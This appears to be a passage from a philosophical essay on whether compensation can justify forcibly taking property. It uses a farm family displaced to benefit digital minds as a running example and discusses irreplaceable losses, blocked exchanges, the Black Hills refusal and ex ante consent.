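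Most economists think someone who ranks two outcomes equally has no complaint about being moved from one to the other. Goodin replies by distinguishing two kinds of indifference. A traveler may be indifferent between two roads to Glasgow because both get him there, or between Glasgow and Edinburgh because he would enjoy both cities equally. Sending him to the other city changes what he is doing as well as how he does it. Goodin thinks forcing such changes on people makes their lives less coherent and overrides their choice of what to pursue.

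He concludes that ends-displacing compensation cannot legitimize a deliberate taking that would otherwise be wrong. After an accident, it may be the best anyone can do, and people should receive it. A government may pay £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by snipers, but that does not justify using the figure to decide whether to buy flak jackets that would save soldiers' lives.

Goodin's appeal to choice seems too broad. He imagines someone selling his house without his permission, for an excellent price that he would have accepted. He would still object that he never agreed. But he could make the same objection if the seller had moved him into an identical house next door, which would replace his means almost perfectly.

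It is also hard to decide what a person's ends are. If the family's end is to farm together, a similar farm replaces their means, but if it is to farm the land their grandparents cleared, nothing does. If it is to live well, even the cruise counts as a replacement. An official could make almost any payment look adequate by describing the family's ends broadly enough, so the family's own description should normally take priority.

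### Why a substitute can fail

The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one option does not settle the choice. Suppose the family cannot rank keeping the farm against receiving $10 million and living by the sea. If the two were equally good, adding $10,000 to the payment would make the second option better, so if the family still cannot rank them with the extra money, they were not equally good.

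Goodin objects that calling options incommensurable makes hard choices too easy. His example is Sartre's student, who must either stay with his elderly mother or join the French Resistance. Goodin says that if neither choice is better, the student might as well flip a coin. Raz can answer that people flip coins between options they regard as equal, whereas the student would remain torn even if one option improved slightly.

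Incommensurability creates a problem for premise 3, which requires a payment that leaves the owners "no worse off". The inequality that defines full compensation gives each outcome a number, which assumes that the family can rank them all. If they can't, a payment of $8 million, $10 million or $15 million might leave them no worse off without leaving them at least as well off. The authority could then satisfy the wording of premise 3 with a payment that the family had good reason to refuse. To protect the family's interests, the premise has to require an outcome that they rank at least as high as keeping the farm, and no payment in that range would provide one.

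Raz also thinks refusing to trade some things for money is part of valuing them properly. A person who would sell her friendships does not have friends in the ordinary sense. If the family regard their land this way, doubling the offer does not address their objection.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount or type of value it has, or for its special relation to them. The blog post *Destroying one ecosystem and constructing another* illustrates the idea with a policy that would let developers flatten Blenheim Palace for a shopping mall if they built an equally beautiful replica nearby. Most people would find this disturbing, although the amount of beauty would stay the same.

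Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who want to maximize value can explain many such examples by counting historical significance as part of the original's value, which makes the replica worth less. On that explanation, a more valuable use of the site could still justify the demolition. Cohen's bias is not absolute either, according to a review of his book *Finding Oneself in the Other*. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen declining to say how far the bias should guide practice when it conflicts with other truths.

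If Cohen is right, the authority cannot justify replacing the farm just by showing that happy digital minds would be more valuable. But the minds in storage also already exist, and people could value them as particular beings. Cohen's reasoning therefore supports both sides if the taking would save those minds from deletion, but only the family if the authority wants the site to create new minds.

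### Why payment fails in different cases

Depending on the loss, a payment can fail to compensate someone because no sum is enough, because money is the wrong kind of thing to offer, or because the person who should receive it no longer exists.

Money can support a dead person's dependents, but it cannot compensate the person who died. Compensation for other losses can also come after the victims have died. In Chapman's *Compensatory Justice*, Ellen Frankel Paul describes the payments that Congress approved in 1988 for people of Japanese ancestry whom the United States had interned during the Second World War. Of about 120,000 internees, only 60,000 were still alive to qualify for $20,000 each, and heirs could collect only if an internee died after the law passed. Payment can still deter killing. Courts sometimes award damages for lost enjoyment of life to people too badly brain-damaged to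 know what they have lost, and Goodin explains these awards by the principle that killing someone should not cost less than maiming them.

Someone who survives a serious injury or illness can still be compensated, but money may do too little for them. Goodin borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a woman would pay $5,000 to reduce her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%. She seems to value a healthy breast at $100,000 ($5,000 ÷ 0.05). Yet she might sensibly insure herself only for her medical bills, because another $100,000 would not restore the breast. Treatment and equipment can replace some lost abilities, so part of the loss may be replaceable even when the whole is not.

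The main problem with paying for ancestral land is that money is the wrong kind of thing to replace it. In *The Irreplaceability of Place*, Madock (2021) discusses island nations that may lose their territory to rising seas. He argues that a homeland connects people to their past, has a personal value for them that another people's homeland would lack, and can become sacred. In his view, even an exact copy, which he calls a "cloneland", would be inadequate. He adds that offering someone money for the right to destroy her homeland may demean her by reducing the homeland to a market value. Madock accepts that some people feel no attachment to their homeland, so these obstacles depend on what the land means to its owners.

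A way of life depends on other people. Madock imagines a coastal society whose rites of passage involve the tides and whose foods mark important occasions. Giving each member enough money to live comfortably inland would not replace the rites, because no individual can buy a shared practice. Moving the whole community to another coast might preserve some of this way of life. If the members scatter instead, their children may never learn to value the old practices. The children might not feel any loss, but that would not compensate their parents.

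Self-government belongs to the community, so payments to individuals go to the wrong party. Money is also a poor substitute for the power to make laws, but something else might restore that power. Madock reports a proposal by Frank Dietrich and Joachim Wündisch that states responsible for climate change should give displaced island nations territory of their own. In Goodin's terms, this would replace the means of self-government, though not the homeland. It would work only while the community still existed to govern the new territory.

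### From "cannot be compensated" to "may not be taken"

Nozick observes that if people may cross a boundary only by paying full compensation, then injuries that nobody can compensate are in effect forbidden. Unless the rule is correct and has no exceptions, this doesn't show that such injuries are always wrong.

Feinberg's cabin case suggests that there are exceptions. Suppose the backpacker can survive the night only by burning a box that contains the only photographs of the owner's dead parents. He cannot replace the photographs, and perhaps no sum would make up for their loss. It still seems permissible to burn them, although he should burn anything else first. The loss is much harder to justify because they are irreplaceable, but the danger to his life is enough to justify it.

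States also knowingly impose losses that they cannot compensate for. A government that builds a highway can predict that people will die on it, and a government that conscripts soldiers sends some of them to their deaths. Critics of Nozick's inference think such policies are sometimes permissible, so his defenders must either explain how these policies differ from taking the farm or condemn them.

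Roads differ because nobody selects the victims, the people at risk generally benefit from the road, and it may be possible to compensate them for the risk beforehand. Suppose 100,000 drivers each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Each might accept $50 for the risk, or $5 million in total, although none would sell their life for $5 million. The authority has already chosen the farm family's home, so their risk of losing it is not small. This explanation does not cover conscription, which takes particular people who may have refused. A defender of Nozick must either reject conscription or allow an exception for disasters such as invasion.

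Governments impose such losses, but this does not show that they are entitled to. Even if roads and some wars are justified, the critics need to show that what justifies them also justifies taking the farm. Defending a population from invasion averts a catastrophe for people who are already living, whereas running minds that are safe in storage may provide a large benefit without averting a catastrophe. The critics would also have to show that the authority had no less destructive alternative and that the burden did not keep falling on the same people.

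Goodin argues that a policy can be right even if it causes a loss that money can't compensate, but that its supporters must then defend it on grounds other than payment. He discusses a survey for a proposed third London airport, in which 8% of residents said they would not leave their homes at any price. He thinks they would probably admit that getting £5 million for a £5,000 house would make them better off in some sense, but that they meant money could not replace things they would lose, such as friends. The government might still be right on balance to build the airport, but it could not say that these residents had no grounds for complaint.

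Treating every such refusal as a veto would block most large projects. If each household independently had an 8% chance of refusing all offers, a project that needed 50 homes would have only about a 1.5% chance (0.92 to the power of 50) of meeting no refusals. Yet ignoring the refusals would give the most attached owners no more protection than investors. Radin's scale suggests that it would be better to require a stronger justification for taking more personal property.

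### What the farm family could and could not receive

Money can replace most of what the family earn from the farm. They could invest it to produce the same income, or use it to buy machinery and other fields. If they have been selling surplus power, a reliable payment of the same amount would replace that revenue. The authority could satisfy premise 3 for these losses if it also compensated the family for the work and disruption of the change.

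The house is partly replaceable. Another one nearby could shelter the family and keep them close to their friends, which Stern's evidence suggests may matter most. But it would not be the place where they raised their children, and new fields would not contain the orchard they planted or the graves of their relatives. If the family value that particular home and land, money can buy them other satisfactions but cannot replace what they had. Ida Huddleston's remark about what she had "put in place" on her land seems to describe this kind of loss.

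The family would also lose the power to decide what happens to their land. Gaus argues in Chapman's collection that payment can make up for a harm but cannot right a wrong that shows disrespect for a person. If taking the farm over the family's refusal shows such disrespect, part of their complaint will remain even if they buy a better farm with the money.

The authority should therefore try to take only what can be replaced. It might take only the surplus power and leave the house, orchard and graves, or redesign the computing center to fit on fields that the family would exchange for others. If the center needs the whole site, premise 3 is false for a family attached to it in these ways. The authority would then need a justification that does not depend on full compensation, such as an imminent danger to the minds that nothing else could avert. It would still owe the family whatever money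 and help could do for them, but it could not claim that the payment made up for everything they lost.

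## The objection to putting a price on some entitlements

Some philosophers think certain things should not be sold, even when the seller is happy with the price. This differs from the objection about irreplaceable losses, which is that money does too little for the owner. If these philosophers are right, there may be things that nobody should buy from humans on behalf of digital minds at any price. The most likely examples are political control and a person's last secure home.

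### Blocked exchanges

In *Spheres of Justice*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1983) calls an exchange "blocked" when a society does not let people buy the good with money. His list includes human beings, political power, criminal justice, freedom of speech and religion, marriage rights, exemptions from military service, public offices, and prizes. It also includes "trades of last resort", which people accept only because they are desperate.

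Walzer thinks each kind of good should be distributed by its own principle, which depends on what the good means to the people who share it. Offices should go to qualified people and honors to those who have earned them. He doesn't mind some people being richer than others, so long as their money does not bring them power, office or favorable verdicts.

This explains why votes are on the list. Someone who bought enough of them would rule over everybody, including the citizens who refused to sell. Someone who bought an official post would likewise have authority over others merely because he was rich. Freedom is on the list because a person who becomes someone's property loses their standing in every other part of life.

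### Three arguments against a price

Later writers have given several reasons for keeping some things off the market, often without distinguishing between them. The main reasons are easier to assess when stated as premises.

- *Corruption:* (1) Some goods call for respect, love or reverence. (2) Putting a price on such a good treats it as something to use and trade. (3) We have reason not to treat goods in ways that degrade them. So we have reason not to put a price on these goods.
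- *Unfair pressure:* (1) A sale is legitimate only if the seller agrees freely. (2) People in severe need, or with far less bargaining power than the buyer, often do not agree freely. So their sales may be illegitimate.
- *Unequal standing:* (1) People should be able to deal with one another as equals. (2) Markets in some goods leave certain people subordinate to others. So we have reason to block or regulate those markets.

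The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defends a version of the corruption argument. Sandel does too in *What Money Can't Buy*, where he distinguishes it from the argument about pressure. If everyone were equally rich, the complaint about pressure would no longer apply, but the complaint that a price degrades the good would remain.

The philosopher Debra Satz emphasizes equal standing. *A mistake in the commodification debate* (2017) explains that she looks for markets that are extremely harmful to individuals or to society, or whose participants are vulnerable or have diminished agency. She doubts that the idea of corruption helps much in deciding where markets belong. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, she accepts that selling a friendship destroys it, but she thinks few goods are like that. People can regard food as a basic need and still see nothing wrong with selling spaghetti.

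Her point weakens the corruption argument as applied to land. People who love their farms have always bought and sold farms, and this does not seem to have stopped them from loving their farms. The argument is more plausible for land that a people holds sacred.

### What people may do for free

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski (2016), in *Markets without Limits*, reply that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. They allow for what they call incidental limits, as when someone may not sell a guitar only because they have promised to give it away. Their later paper *If You Can Do It For Free* states the thesis more cautiously, saying that for anything people may give away, there is some realistic way to structure a market so that selling it is permissible.

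Someone might offer to pay humans to surrender political control to digital minds. A citizen may decline to vote, but she may not give her vote to someone else, so the thesis does not allow her to sell it. An electorate, however, could decide without payment to share power with digital minds. The cautious thesis then implies that some paid version would be permissible, perhaps a referendum with an equal payment to every citizen and a right to reverse the decision later.

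Even that version seems doubtful. The payment gives voters a reason to say yes that is unrelated to how well they would be governed, and the decision would bind children who had no vote. Brennan and Jaworski could treat this as another incidental limit by arguing that voters owe it to one another to decide for good reasons. That would save their thesis, but they would have to concede that this market should be avoided.

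The arguments for allowing sale are more convincing when applied to homes. A widow may give her only house to her children and trust them to look after her, so it is hard to see why she may never sell it. The worry is that she might sell because she cannot otherwise afford food. A law could address much of that worry by letting her stay in the house for life, or by requiring that she have another secure home before the sale goes through.

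None of this justifies an authority taking property from an owner who has refused its offer. The farm family may give their land to anyone they like, but that doesn't imply that anyone may take it from them in exchange for compensation.

### When nobody sells

In a forced transfer, an official sets a price for the entitlement even though no one is selling it. *Moral limits of what exactly* distinguishes alienation, commodification, marketization and privatization as sources of concern about markets. In the ordinary senses of those words, a compensated taking involves alienation, because the owner loses the thing, and arguably commodification, because someone prices it, but it need not involve a market.

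The argument from unfair pressure no longer applies in its original form, because a taking involves no agreement that pressure could invalidate. The owner can instead make the simpler complaint that she never agreed. She may still face pressure afterwards, if she is so poor that she has to accept a payment she regards as an insult.

The corruption argument depends on what the payment is for. Courts award damages for deaths without implying that anyone may kill for that sum, so naming a figure does not always degrade what was lost. But if the authority values the family's land at $10 million and claims that paying this entitles it to the land, it treats the land as a commodity against the express wishes of people who value it differently. The corruption argument is then stronger than it would be after a voluntary sale, because willing sellers put a price on the land themselves.

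Satz's concern about equal standing applies even when nobody sells anything. People who have lost their political control or their last secure home depend on whoever now has power over them, whether they sold what they lost or had it taken by force. Money does not restore their standing if someone else can change the rules about money. This is the best of the three arguments for protecting humans against compensated takings, but it covers only entitlements that keep people independent. It does not cover the farm's surplus power, because losing that would not make the family subordinate to anyone.

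### How people respond to offers of money

Offering compensation can make people less willing to accept a burden, although economists usually expect the opposite. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, then asked again with an offer of compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) gives the results from their 1997 paper. Support fell from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another survey of 206. The offers went as high as $8,700 per person, but the amount made no difference.

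Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attribute the fall to crowding-out, in which an outside reward weakens a motive people already had, in this case a sense of civic duty. Residents may also have inferred from the offer that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines* reports a large randomized experiment in Germany in which payments to individuals reduced acceptance of new lines and payments to communities had no effect. It raises both crowding-out and inferred danger as possible explanations. If people took the offer as a warning, the fall in support is not evidence that they object to a price.

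Other studies of nuclear waste sites have had mixed results. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* and found that offering an annual payment did not significantly reduce opposition. Trust in the Department of Energy and fears for future generations mattered more. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found in a randomized choice experiment that economic incentives could help overcome local opposition to nuclear waste. The published version, *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, describes a scheme that combined payment with a local referendum. Having a vote might make an offer look less like a bribe, though the experiment does not establish that.

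The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied more extreme reactions. He calls it a taboo tradeoff when someone weighs a sacred value, such as a life, against an ordinary one, such as money. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, people read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a transplant to save a boy named Johnny or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants judged the administrator more harshly if he thought about it for a long time, even if he then saved Johnny. When he had to choose between saving Johnny and saving another child, a tragic tradeoff between two lives, they thought better of him for taking his time.

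Tetlock's participants were mostly students considering imaginary cases, and later work suggested that people compromise on "sacred" values when keeping them requires a large enough sacrifice. Ginges, Atran and colleagues therefore tested people with a stake in a real dispute (*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, 2007). They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They classed anyone who rejected every trade over an issue, however great the benefit to their people, as a moral absolutist on that issue. About 46% of the settlers were absolutists on land, about 54% of the students were absolutists on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about 80% of the refugees were absolutists on the right of return.

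Each participant responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version for settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. The second version added a material benefit, such as $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, the Palestinians would also give up something sacred to them, their claim to a right of return.

The material benefit made non-absolutists less opposed to the deal but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Symbolic concessions by the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the Palestinian students, a symbolic Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Atran (Library of Social Science website, 2016) describes related research with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

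An authority that doubles its offer after a refusal could therefore make matters worse, because an increase that persuades one family may insult another. These experiments measure people's reactions and cannot show that the reactions are justified. People once found life insurance distasteful too. But the experiments are evidence against the assumption that everyone who refuses is waiting for more money.

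### The Black Hills

For more than four decades, the Sioux Nation has refused compensation for the Black Hills of what is now South Dakota. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the history in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, which followed a war over settlers' incursions, the United States pledged the Great Sioux Reservation, including the Black Hills, to the Sioux for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". No part of the reservation could be ceded unless three-fourths of the adult men signed.

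In 1874 an army expedition under George Armstrong Custer confirmed that the hills contained gold. The army kept prospectors out until November 1875, when President Grant secretly decided that it should stop doing so. The government had by then appointed a commission to negotiate with the Sioux. Sioux leaders would not sell for less than $70 million, and the commission offered $6 million, or $400,000 a year in rent.

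After the Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, the army took the weapons and horses of those who surrendered, which left them dependent on government rations. Congress then declared that it would stop funding rations unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. A new commission brought a treaty it had already written, and only 10% of the adult men signed. Congress enacted the terms anyway in February 1877.

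The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a special act in 1920, and they lost in 1942. They began a second claim in 1950, and in 1980 the Supreme Court agreed that Congress had taken the land and owed just compensation, since the promised rations bore no relation to the land's value. In *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979), the U.S. Court of Claims had awarded $17.1 million, the market value in 1877, plus 5% simple interest a year. Over 103 years, that interest comes to about $88 million, for a total of roughly $105 million. Compound interest would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion.

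The tribes did not take the money, and the Interior Department invested it in trust. According to PBS NewsHour's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* (2011), the tribes held that the land was never for sale and that accepting payment would amount to selling it. They also regarded the hills as the spiritual center of the Sioux nation. Theresa Two Bulls, a former president of the Oglala Sioux Tribe, feared that acceptance would end the government's treaty obligations. Lionel Bordeaux, a university president on the Rosebud Reservation, expected individual payments to be gone within two weeks. Unemployment on the Pine Ridge Reservation was above 80% at the time.

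No one outside the tribes and the government knows exactly how much the fund holds. PBS NewsHour put it at $1.3 billion in 2011, and *Black Hills holy lands still not for sale* (Nauman, 2025) reports speculation that the interest alone is worth over $1 billion. When a CNN reporter asked the government for the balance, the Oglala president, Frank Star Comes Out, objected that the request was an underhanded way to get his tribe to implicitly accept the award.

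The refusal is not unanimous. Nineteen members of eight Sioux tribes went to court to have a share of treaty land money paid to individuals. Davies (2019), in *There's more to the Black Hills Settlement than meets the eye*, recalls that many people who now call the land sacred were eager for a payment of $500 in 1980. Sioux leaders once asked $70 million for the hills, which complicates the claim that they were never for sale. But the leaders faced an influx of armed miners and may have named a figure they knew the government would reject.

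The tribes have also pursued other remedies. Bull (2026) reports that they signed an agreement with the Forest Service in March 2026 to share stewardship of more than 13,000 acres. *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal* (Perez, 2026) reports that by June all nine tribal nations in the state had voted to develop legislation to return federal land in the Black Hills. NDN Collective's *All Nine South Dakota Tribes Pass Resolutions Supporting Developing Legislation* adds that the draft leaves out private land and does not settle the treaty claims.

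### Whether a refused award is compensation

Nozick's definition of compensation requires that the person receive the payment, so by that definition the award has not compensated the Sioux. This could seem to make it too easy for a creditor to keep a debtor in debt by refusing payment. If the owner of the Reynolds had offered $500 for the damaged dock and the dock's owner had torn up the check, we would probably say the shipowner had done his part. A refusal can release someone from blame for not paying, even though the loss remains.

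The Black Hills award differs from that check because the tribes believe that accepting it would end their claim to the land. The payment would have to make up for losing the claim as well as for the original loss, so it is worth less to them than its face value. It also came a century late, after the people who lost the land had died. The tribal governments' refusal is therefore reasonable given their own priorities. It is harder to say what follows for members who would rather have the money, since a payment that fails to compensate the nation might still leave some of them better off.

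The authority could run into the same problem with the farm. If it deposited $10 million in the family's name and they never touched it, premise 4 would arguably be true, because the authority had paid, but premise 3 would still be false. The authority could find out what they object to by offering money that doesn't imply a sale. Edward Charging Elk of the Rosebud Sioux Tribe proposed something similar in 2011, according to PBS NewsHour. Under his proposal, the government would return 1.3 million acres, pay about $7 million a year for the use of resources, and relabel the trust fund as back rent. The tribes could then accept the money without agreeing that they had sold anything. The authority could likewise offer the family rent for a limited term and state in writing that cashing the checks concedes nothing. If they still refused, it would know that they weren't refusing just because the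 payment was called a price.

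## Consent in advance and consent that was never given

The award for the Black Hills came a century after the taking, and the tribes could still refuse it. Some writers argue that people can receive compensation before anyone knows who will lose, which is called ex ante compensation. On this view, a good chance of gaining compensates someone for a small chance of losing, so those who lose need not be paid afterward. If they are right, an authority acting for digital minds could take a few farms under a rule that benefited most people and owe the unlucky owners nothing more.

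### The losing lottery ticket

The legal scholar Richard Posner argued in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm* (1980) that the law should aim to maximize total wealth. Policies that increase total wealth pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, but they can leave some people with uncompensated losses. Posner argued that these people have often consented to their losses, as someone who buys a lottery ticket without fraud or pressure consents to the loss if the ticket does not win.

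He extended this to property. Suppose a house would be worth $200,000 if the local factory were certain to stay and $100,000 if it left. If buyers think there is a 10% chance that it will leave, they will pay about $190,000. If the factory does leave, the $10,000 discount has already compensated the buyer for the risk. Similarly, people will pay less for farmland if they know an authority may take it without payment. But a family that owned its farm before this rule existed received no discount, and its land loses value on the day the authority announces the rule, even if the authority never takes the farm.

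Nobody explicitly agrees to the risk of being hit by a careful driver, so Posner needed a looser idea of consent for accidents. Driving may be cheaper if drivers pay only for accidents that are their fault than if they pay for every injury. He thought drivers would choose the cheaper rule and insure themselves, so the law could treat them as having agreed to that rule. A pedestrian who never drives faces the same danger but saves no money on driving.

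The philosopher Jules Coleman replied in *Efficiency, Utility, and Wealth Maximization* (1980) that compensation and consent are different. The owner of the dock that the Reynolds damaged was entitled to $500, but he had not agreed to the damage. Favorable odds do not show agreement either. If a stranger takes a dollar from a woman's purse and leaves a lottery ticket worth two dollars on average, she has gained in expectation, but she has not agreed to buy the ticket. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin likewise objected in *Why Efficiency?* (1980) that having an interest in a rule is not the same as consenting to it.

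### What each kind of consent can justify

Actual consent to a risk can justify a great deal. Suppose 20 farm families each accept $500,000 now in return for letting the authority buy one of their farms, chosen by lot, for a further $3 million. The family whose farm is chosen has no complaint about having to sell, even if it now regrets the deal, provided it understood the terms and was free to refuse them. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, points out that agreeing to do something if a certain event occurs is still actual consent. Her example is an offer to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car has not been repaired by then. The families would have waived their claims, so the authority would not need premise 1, which allows takings without consent.

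Stark explains that tacit consent is also actual consent, but people give it through their actions, such as by accepting the benefits of an arrangement. A farmer who joins an energy cooperative and collects its yearly payments may have tacitly agreed to its rules for sharing power. Staying in a country whose government can take farms is much weaker evidence of agreement, because the farm family could show disagreement only by leaving, which would mean giving up the farm they want to keep.

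Hypothetical consent is what someone would have agreed to if asked. Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One proposes throwing in the hand, and the other refuses because he knows he is going to win. He would have agreed to the proposal before the game, but he never actually agreed to it, so he is not bound by any agreement. The argument for throwing in the hand is that it is fair, and his hypothetical agreement adds nothing to that argument.

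In another of Dworkin's examples, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, the farm family might have sold for $1.5 million before anyone wanted the site for its power, but that does not entitle the authority to buy at that price now.

Dworkin does think hypothetical consent matters when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would agree to a transfusion when awake, that helps justify giving him one, because it reflects what he wants at the time. An authority could reason this way about an owner it could not reach, but the farm family can be reached and has refused.

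Hayenhjelm argues that we could not infer people's consent even from perfect knowledge of their preferences. She imagines a voter who has read about one candidate's policies but not yet about the other's. The voter currently prefers the first candidate, but nobody may cast her vote for her on that basis. Consent protects, among other things, her choice of when she knows enough to decide.

Stark defends hypothetical consent in moral theory. We think people must avoid harming others even if they never agreed to, so the lack of actual agreement is no objection to a moral principle. This defense could help someone who thinks reasonable people would accept premise 1 as a general principle, but it does not make the family's refusal count as permission.

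### Choosing from behind a veil

Two well-known theories are based on what people would choose if they did not know who they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes John Rawls's version as a general agreement among free and equal persons on the basic terms of cooperation for their society. The parties do not know their own talents or ambitions. Rawls thought they would protect basic liberties and allow inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off.

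The economist John Harsanyi instead imagined someone with an equal chance of being each person, who would choose whatever gave the highest expected well-being. In 1955 he also proved a theorem that does not need a veil of ignorance. As Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) summarize it in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, a society that evaluates risks by expected utility and prefers any policy that improves everyone's prospects must rank policies by a weighted sum of individuals' expected utilities.

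The result depends on who is behind the veil. If the choice affected a family of five and 600 digital minds, someone with an equal chance of being any of them would have less than a 1% chance of being human. They would almost certainly favor taking the farm, and would care little whether the family received anything. The result would then be much the same as under simple utilitarianism.

Dworkin's objection applies here too. Before a race, it may be in the interest of someone with a ticket on a long shot to sell it for twice what he paid, but that does not entitle anyone to take it from him at that price when the horse is about to win. Similarly, the farm family now knows that it has the farm, and the fact that it would have accepted a gamble before it knew this is not a reason to enforce the gamble now.

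### A scheme that could afford to pay

Suppose a scheme gives 99% of people a gain of 100 each and costs the other 1% a loss of 2,000 each. Each person's expected gain beforehand is

(0.99 × 100) − (0.01 × 2,000) = 79.

The losers still end up 2,000 worse off. In a group of 100 people there is one loser, so full compensation costs 2,000, or 20 per person. If only the 99 winners contribute, each pays about 20.2 and keeps 79.8.

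To compare the two versions beforehand, suppose everyone starts with 2,100 and values wealth by its logarithm, so losing half of it is equally bad for rich and poor. The last column shows the guaranteed gain that such a person would value as much as each version of the scheme.

| | Each winner | The loser | Equivalent certain gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without compensation | +100 | −2,000 | about 33 |
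| With full compensation | +79.8 | 0 | about 79 |

These cautious people would accept the scheme without compensation if the only alternative were no scheme, but they would much prefer the version that pays the loser. So a planner who appeals to what they would have agreed to has a reason to pay. Harsanyi's chooser would also prefer compensation, given this way of valuing wealth. Rawls designed his principles for a society's basic institutions, not for single schemes, but a concern for the worst-off person also supports compensation.

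The planner might have an excuse not to pay if compensation were very expensive to deliver, perhaps because people made false claims or officials couldn't identify the losers. In this example, though, delivering the 2,000 could cost almost another 7,900 before the winners' gains ran out. People choosing beforehand would accept a smaller cost, up to about 46 per head, before they preferred no compensation. A planner could also reasonably leave people to buy their own insurance if it were cheap and everyone knew about the risk, as Posner assumed of drivers. If neither excuse applies, good odds may explain why someone would have accepted the risk, but they don't justify letting the winners keep the extra 20.

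### The complaint of whoever loses

The same question divides contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in holding that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so small benefits to many people cannot together outweigh a large burden on one person. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) explains how contractualists disagree about risk.

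Ex ante contractualists discount each person's burden by the probability that it will occur. In the scheme above, everyone has an expected gain of 79, so nobody can complain. Ex post contractualists count the full burden if it is foreseeable that someone will bear it, even if nobody knows who. Someone will lose 2,000, and no winner gains more than 100, so the loser can reject the scheme.

Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view partly with an argument about mass vaccination. If a vaccine with a tiny risk is a good gamble for one child, a doctor may give it to her. Vaccinating a million children amounts to a million such gambles, so the program is not wrong just because some child will almost certainly suffer. This reasoning is persuasive for vaccines, because each child takes a risk for their own benefit, but it works less well for takings. The authority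 cannot split its program into separate gambles that each benefit the person who takes it, because the winners' gains come from the farms that the losers give up.

Endörfer discusses debris from planes, which occasionally injures people on the ground, including some who never fly. Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses an arm this way. His risk was one in a million, but ten million people faced the same risk, so about ten injuries were expected. Ex post contractualism seems to prohibit air travel, which is hard to accept. The ex ante view permits it, but Endörfer argues that this view cannot explain why Jeb should be compensated for the injury he actually suffers, instead of receiving a sum discounted by how unlikely it was.

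If compensation for losing an arm were $2 million, the discounted sum would be $2. Paying $2 to each of the ten million people would cost $20 million, the same as paying ten injured people $2 million each. Someone who thinks Jeb should receive the $2 million is using the ex post standard to decide what he is owed. Endörfer thinks compensation also makes the ex post view less restrictive, since a victim who will receive adequate payment has a weaker objection. In the scheme above, full compensation would remove the loser's complaint of 2,000, but it would do less for Jeb because money does not replace his arm.

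Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the ex ante view has other implications contractualists would find very hard to accept. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk, not by risks that reflect only our ignorance. If the authority has already chosen a farm but kept the choice secret, each of 100 owners may reasonably estimate their risk at 1%, but the objective risk for the chosen farm's owner is close to 100%.

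In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) offer another argument against relying on odds. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first would leave both with considerably impaired vision and a well-being of 0.8 each. The second would leave one child with perfect sight and a well-being of 1, and the other with a severe impairment and a well-being of 0.65. Each child is equally likely to get perfect sight, so the second medicine gives each an expected well-being of 0.825.

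Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that if Teresa knew Adam would be the lucky one, she should choose the first medicine for Bill's sake, and that if she knew it would be Bill, she should choose it for Adam's sake. She therefore knows that she would choose the first medicine with full information, whichever child is lucky, and should choose it now. A defender of the ex ante view can reply that each child's guardian would prefer the gamble. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the guardians prefer it only because they do not know what will happen to their own child.

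Their argument depends on the judgment that the worse-off child should have priority when the outcome is certain. Someone who would impose a loss of 2,000 on a known person to give 99 others 100 each has no reason to change their mind when they don't know who will lose. But anyone who would compensate a known loser should also plan to compensate an unknown one. In any case, the authority can't appeal to the odds once it names the farm it wants, because the family's chance of losing the farm is then close to 100%. Even an ex ante contractualist would give the family's complaint almost its full weight.

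### When all humans lose together

A scheme for digital minds could put every human at risk at once. Suppose there is a 99% chance that everyone gains 100 and a 1% chance that everyone loses 2,000. Each person's expected gain is 79, as before, but in the bad outcome there are no lucky humans to pay the unlucky ones. Saving 20 per person beforehand would cover only 1% of full compensation, and the scheme might take the savings too.

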